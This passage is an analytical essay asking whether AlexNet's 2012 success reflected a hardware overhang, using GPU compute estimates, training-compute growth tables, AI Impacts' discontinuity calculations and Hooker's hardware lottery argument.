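The two claims imply different dates for AlexNet if graphics cards had always been twice as fast for the same price. If computing power was the bottleneck, AlexNet would have come about two years earlier, since hardware takes roughly that long to double in speed, whereas if know-how or belief was the bottleneck, it would still have come in about 2012. A good CNN program for GPUs in 2008, together with a vision community eager to try it, would have changed little if computing power was the limit, but could have brought the result forward by years if it was not.

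Both claims can be true of different periods. In 2005, a training run would have taken at least eleven years on one graphics card, so hardly any useful capacity lay idle. By the end of 2009, a run would have taken about 16 days on a consumer gaming card, if the card had had enough memory.

The 2012 winner, AlexNet, came from a small university group with two gaming cards, although Google had far more computing power. This also favors idle hardware as the explanation for the last years before 2012. If computing power had been the limit until the last moment, the first success should have come from whoever had the most of it, and at great expense. AI Impacts describes this as the alternative to an overhang, in which software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful system is very expensive and stays rare.

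A reader commenting on Understanding AI's history raises a third possibility. He argues that the parts of AlexNet did not work separately, so the skeptics had been right about each of them, and only the combination was new. Hsu likewise writes that each element needed the others. If so, whichever part arrives first will look like an overhang until the last one arrives, and "overhang" describes little more than the order in which they arrived.

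### How much capacity lay unused before 2012

An overhang builds up only when hardware improves faster than people's use of it grows. From the 1950s to 2010, the two grew at about the same rate, so no reserve of ordinary computing power had built up since the 1980s.

GPUs changed this within a few years. The old trend line reaches about 2 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010, which is a little over a day's work for a desktop processor doing 2 billion operations a second. Two GTX 580 cards, on sale from late that year, could do about 10^12 operations a second on AlexNet. In a month they could therefore do

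10^12 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP,

or about 13,000 times as much as the trend. A factor of 500 comes from the faster hardware and a factor of 26 from letting it run for a month. The second factor was nothing new, since researchers could always have let their computers run longer. The first was recent, and in 2010 very few people were using it for neural networks.

Interest in general-purpose GPU computing was even falling. Understanding AI, quoting the journalist Steven Witt, reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Scientists in many fields downloaded CUDA, so the decline doesn't show what machine learning researchers were doing. But it suggests that Nvidia had more computing power to offer than its customers wanted.

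Some computing capacity went unused before 2012, but not for long. A small laboratory could obtain the necessary hardware from about the end of 2009. Allowing a year for trial runs, a lack of know-how and of belief in the approach can explain at most two years of delay.

Some of the capacity was already in use before AlexNet. Several groups had trained neural networks on GPUs by 2010, and between May 2011 and September 2012 Cireşan's group in Lugano won four image-recognition contests with CNNs trained this way. The compute used to train models did not jump in 2012. The technique was already spreading from a few specialists to a whole field, and AlexNet made it spread faster.

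### How easily others repeated the result

Once other groups had the know-how, they could repeat AlexNet quickly and with little hardware, as we would expect if know-how was the missing ingredient. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University, used a network very similar to AlexNet, trained on the same 1.2 million images. According to OpenAI's worked examples, training took twelve days on a single GTX 580.

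Other laboratories quickly repeated the result, but this alone is weak evidence of an overhang. The same would be expected if hardware had only just become cheap enough, because it would have become cheap enough for every laboratory at about the same time. The age of the hardware is more informative. Zeiler and Fergus used a graphics card that had been on sale since late 2010, so prices did not need to fall further between then and 2012.

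Krizhevsky's program, cuda-convnet, also meant that other laboratories no longer had to write fast GPU code for convolution, which had been among the hardest parts of the project. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, the program was good enough to remain the industry standard for several years and powered the first couple of years of the deep learning boom.

Judging by prices, skill also seems to have been scarcer than hardware. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed, about 44,000 times the price of their two graphics cards. The sum also covered whatever the three might do next, so it doesn't measure the market price of AlexNet alone. Even so, Google decided it needed the people, although it already had far more computers than any university.

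### Where the 300,000-fold increase came from

If 2012 released an overhang, training compute should have grown faster afterwards than hardware prices fell. It grew much faster, rising 300,000-fold, or 18.2 doublings, in the about five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in OpenAI's series. Part of this growth came from cheaper computing and part from larger budgets, and a rough calculation can separate the two.

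AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware that cost "single digit millions of dollars" to buy. Both figures are purchase prices rather than the cost of a single run, so they are comparable.

| Hardware for the largest runs | Growth in hardware spending | Doublings from spending | Doublings from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
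| $1 million | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| $3 million | 3,000-fold | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| $9 million | 9,000-fold | 13.1 | 5.1 |

Higher spending accounts for 55% to 72% of the doublings. If computing speed per dollar doubled every two years, that added about 2.5 doublings. The remaining 2.5 to 6 came from longer training runs, chips designed for neural networks and better use of each chip.

Epoch AI's much lower estimate for AlphaGo Zero reduces the total rise to only about 1,400-fold, and a thousandfold increase in spending would explain nearly all of it. But the hardware for a run that small may also have cost less than OpenAI thought.

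OpenAI's worked examples allow a check that doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero. They list the number of chips, the days of training and the theoretical speed of each chip for several systems. The following table divides each of these figures by AlexNet's. Neural Architecture Search was a Google project in which a program trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design.

| System | Number of chips | Days of training | Speed per chip | Total compute |
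|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG image network, 2014 | 2× | 2.7× | 3.2× | 18× |
| Xception image network, 2016 | 30× | 5.5× | 5.4× | 880× |
| Neural Architecture Search, 2016 | 400× | 5.1× | 2.7× | 5,400× |

In 2014 faster chips still contributed the most to the growth in training compute, but two years later the number of chips mattered far more. Training compute doubled roughly twelve times between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search. Nearly nine of those doublings came from using 800 chips instead of two, and fewer than one and a half came from faster chips.

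Even that small contribution disappears when speed is measured per dollar. The project used Nvidia K40 server cards, which cost much more than gaming cards. At an assumed $5,000 each, 800 of them would cost $4 million, which is within the range OpenAI gave. At that price, they would have delivered only about a quarter as much speed per dollar as a GTX 580, so falling hardware prices explain none of the growth from AlexNet to this project.

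The increase didn't reach every kind of research at once. Thompson and colleagues note that ResNeXt-101, an image classifier from 2017, trained on eight GPUs for just over ten days, whereas NoisyStudent used about 1,000 of Google's own chips for six days in 2019. Image classification, where the boom had started, went from two chips to eight in five years, then to about 1,000 in the next two. If a stock of idle hardware had been released in 2012, the largest increase would have come at the beginning.

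### How long a one-time catch-up could have lasted

In debates about pausing AI development, "overhang" has taken on another meaning. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from December 2023, considers a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger systems as soon as it ended. The worry is that several years of progress would then happen almost at once.

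The long unpopularity of neural networks resembles an unplanned pause of this kind. If AlexNet ended it, compute should have grown very fast until researchers were using all the hardware their budgets allowed, and after that only as fast as hardware improved. AI Impacts looked for this pattern in other technologies and found no clear case. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the post mentioned land speed records as a partial example, though their fast growth did not last. The lack of clear cases makes a large catch-up less likely in general, but AI could still be an exception.

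The size of the unused stock gives an estimate of how long the catch-up could have lasted. With two GTX 580s and a month of patience, a laboratory could have used about 5.5 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 2.4 doublings. After AlexNet, training compute doubled every 5.7 months. At the same time, hardware improvements added to what the same money could buy, at one doubling every 24 months, so the gap closed by

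1/5.7 − 1/24 ≈ 0.134 doublings a month.

At this rate the slack would have lasted about 18 months, until the spring of 2014. After that, a laboratory that kept spending $1,000 on cards could have increased its compute only as fast as hardware improved. But the compute used in well-known systems kept growing at several times that pace for more than a decade.

Assuming a budget larger than $1,000 makes the overhang last longer, but it also changes the meaning of the word from unused hardware to money that could have bought hardware. Google could have spent $5 million on graphics cards in 2012, which would make the slack about 5,000 times larger. The same calculation then gives nine years, so the catch-up would have ended in late 2021, and still larger budgets give later dates. But nobody had bought those cards and left them unused. Companies were spending the money on other things, and they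 moved it to AI because the results made that look profitable.

Recent growth fits the same explanation. At the recent growth rates of training costs and price-performance, spending accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in training compute, slightly more than its share between 2012 and 2018. If growth had come mainly from using up an old reserve of computing power, spending's share should have started small and risen steeply later.

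A weaker version of the overhang claim holds, in which the overhang was released in small steps over many years. Even with enough money, few groups could have trained a model on 800 chips in 2012, because few had the software for it. Each time researchers found a way to use more chips in parallel, hardware that companies already owned became useful for a single large training run. AlexNet's program, which ran on two cards, was an early step.

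### How far AlexNet departed from the trend

If 2012 released an overhang, performance should also have jumped above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) measured the jump as part of a project on sudden breaks in the progress of many technologies. It draws a straight line through the best results of 2010 and 2011, extends it to 2012, and calculates how many years of progress at the old rate would cover the gap between the line and AlexNet's result.

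The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. The line therefore predicts 23.4% for 2012. AI Impacts uses 16.4% for AlexNet, the result without extra training data, which gives

(23.4 − 16.4) / 2.4 ≈ 2.9 years.

A straight line may not suit error rates, since going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal, and got jumps of about four and six years, respectively. The same calculation can be applied to AlexNet's other published scores.

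| Measure | One network (18.2%) | Without extra data (16.4%) | Winning entry (15.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Reciprocal of the error rate | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 7.1 years |

None of these estimates reaches the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a large discontinuity. But a trend based on two data points is fragile, as AI Impacts points out. If the 2011 winner's error had been one percentage point higher, the first method would give more than six years instead of three. The trend also overestimated how much the older methods would improve. The 2012 runner-up had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If the older methods had stopped improving, they would never have closed the gap.

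The size of AlexNet's lead is some evidence that available hardware had gone unused. If computing power had been the limit and its price had fallen steadily, CNNs would have improved steadily too, and the first one to overtake the older methods should have won narrowly. A ten-point lead suggests that a smaller CNN could have won earlier if anyone had entered one, though how much earlier is uncertain. The new techniques of 2011 and 2012 also contributed to the lead, so unused hardware doesn't fully explain it.

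### Why capable hardware went unused

Researchers were slow to adopt GPUs partly because programming GPUs was difficult, even for people with money and conviction. Google's researchers believed in large neural networks in 2012 but still trained theirs on CPUs. Google already had data centers full of CPUs and engineers who knew how to coordinate them, so training on CPUs was the easiest way to start.

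Lack of information was a smaller obstacle. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, Hinton presented his group's speech results at a conference and told about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. He then wrote to Nvidia to mention this and ask for a free card, but the company refused, apparently seeing little reason to encourage the advice.

Most vision researchers did not want to follow it. The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper because it used neural networks held a common opinion. Understanding AI's history describes a 2008 computer science course at Princeton that left its writer thinking neural networks had become a backwater, while Li's team was working on ImageNet in the same building. Li recalls that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass."

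In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker explains how hardware can give rise to such opinions. She says a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines, whether or not it is better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks performed poorly on CPUs, the machines that everyone had, because a CPU fetches data from memory through a single narrow channel, which a network's large matrix multiplications quickly fill. Researchers concluded that the idea was poor, and students learned other methods. Few people still wanted to try neural networks by the time GPUs removed the obstacle.

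This account supports each claim about 2012, but for different periods. Before GPUs were programmable, hardware held neural networks back, and the skeptics' experiments were accurate for the machines they used. After 2007 the experiments were out of date, but the opinions based on them lasted several more years.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the hardware lottery "obviously an incomplete explanation," because the breakthrough of 2010 to 2012 involved many other innovations and prominent scientists had argued against neural networks. The criticism is fair. Reviewers can distrust a method for reasons unrelated to processors, and a researcher who ignored them in 2009 would still have lacked dropout and the published evidence that ReLU networks could do without pre-training. Researchers therefore spent some of the delay after 2009 improving the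 method, and graphics cards would have been partly unused in those years even if everyone had believed in neural networks.
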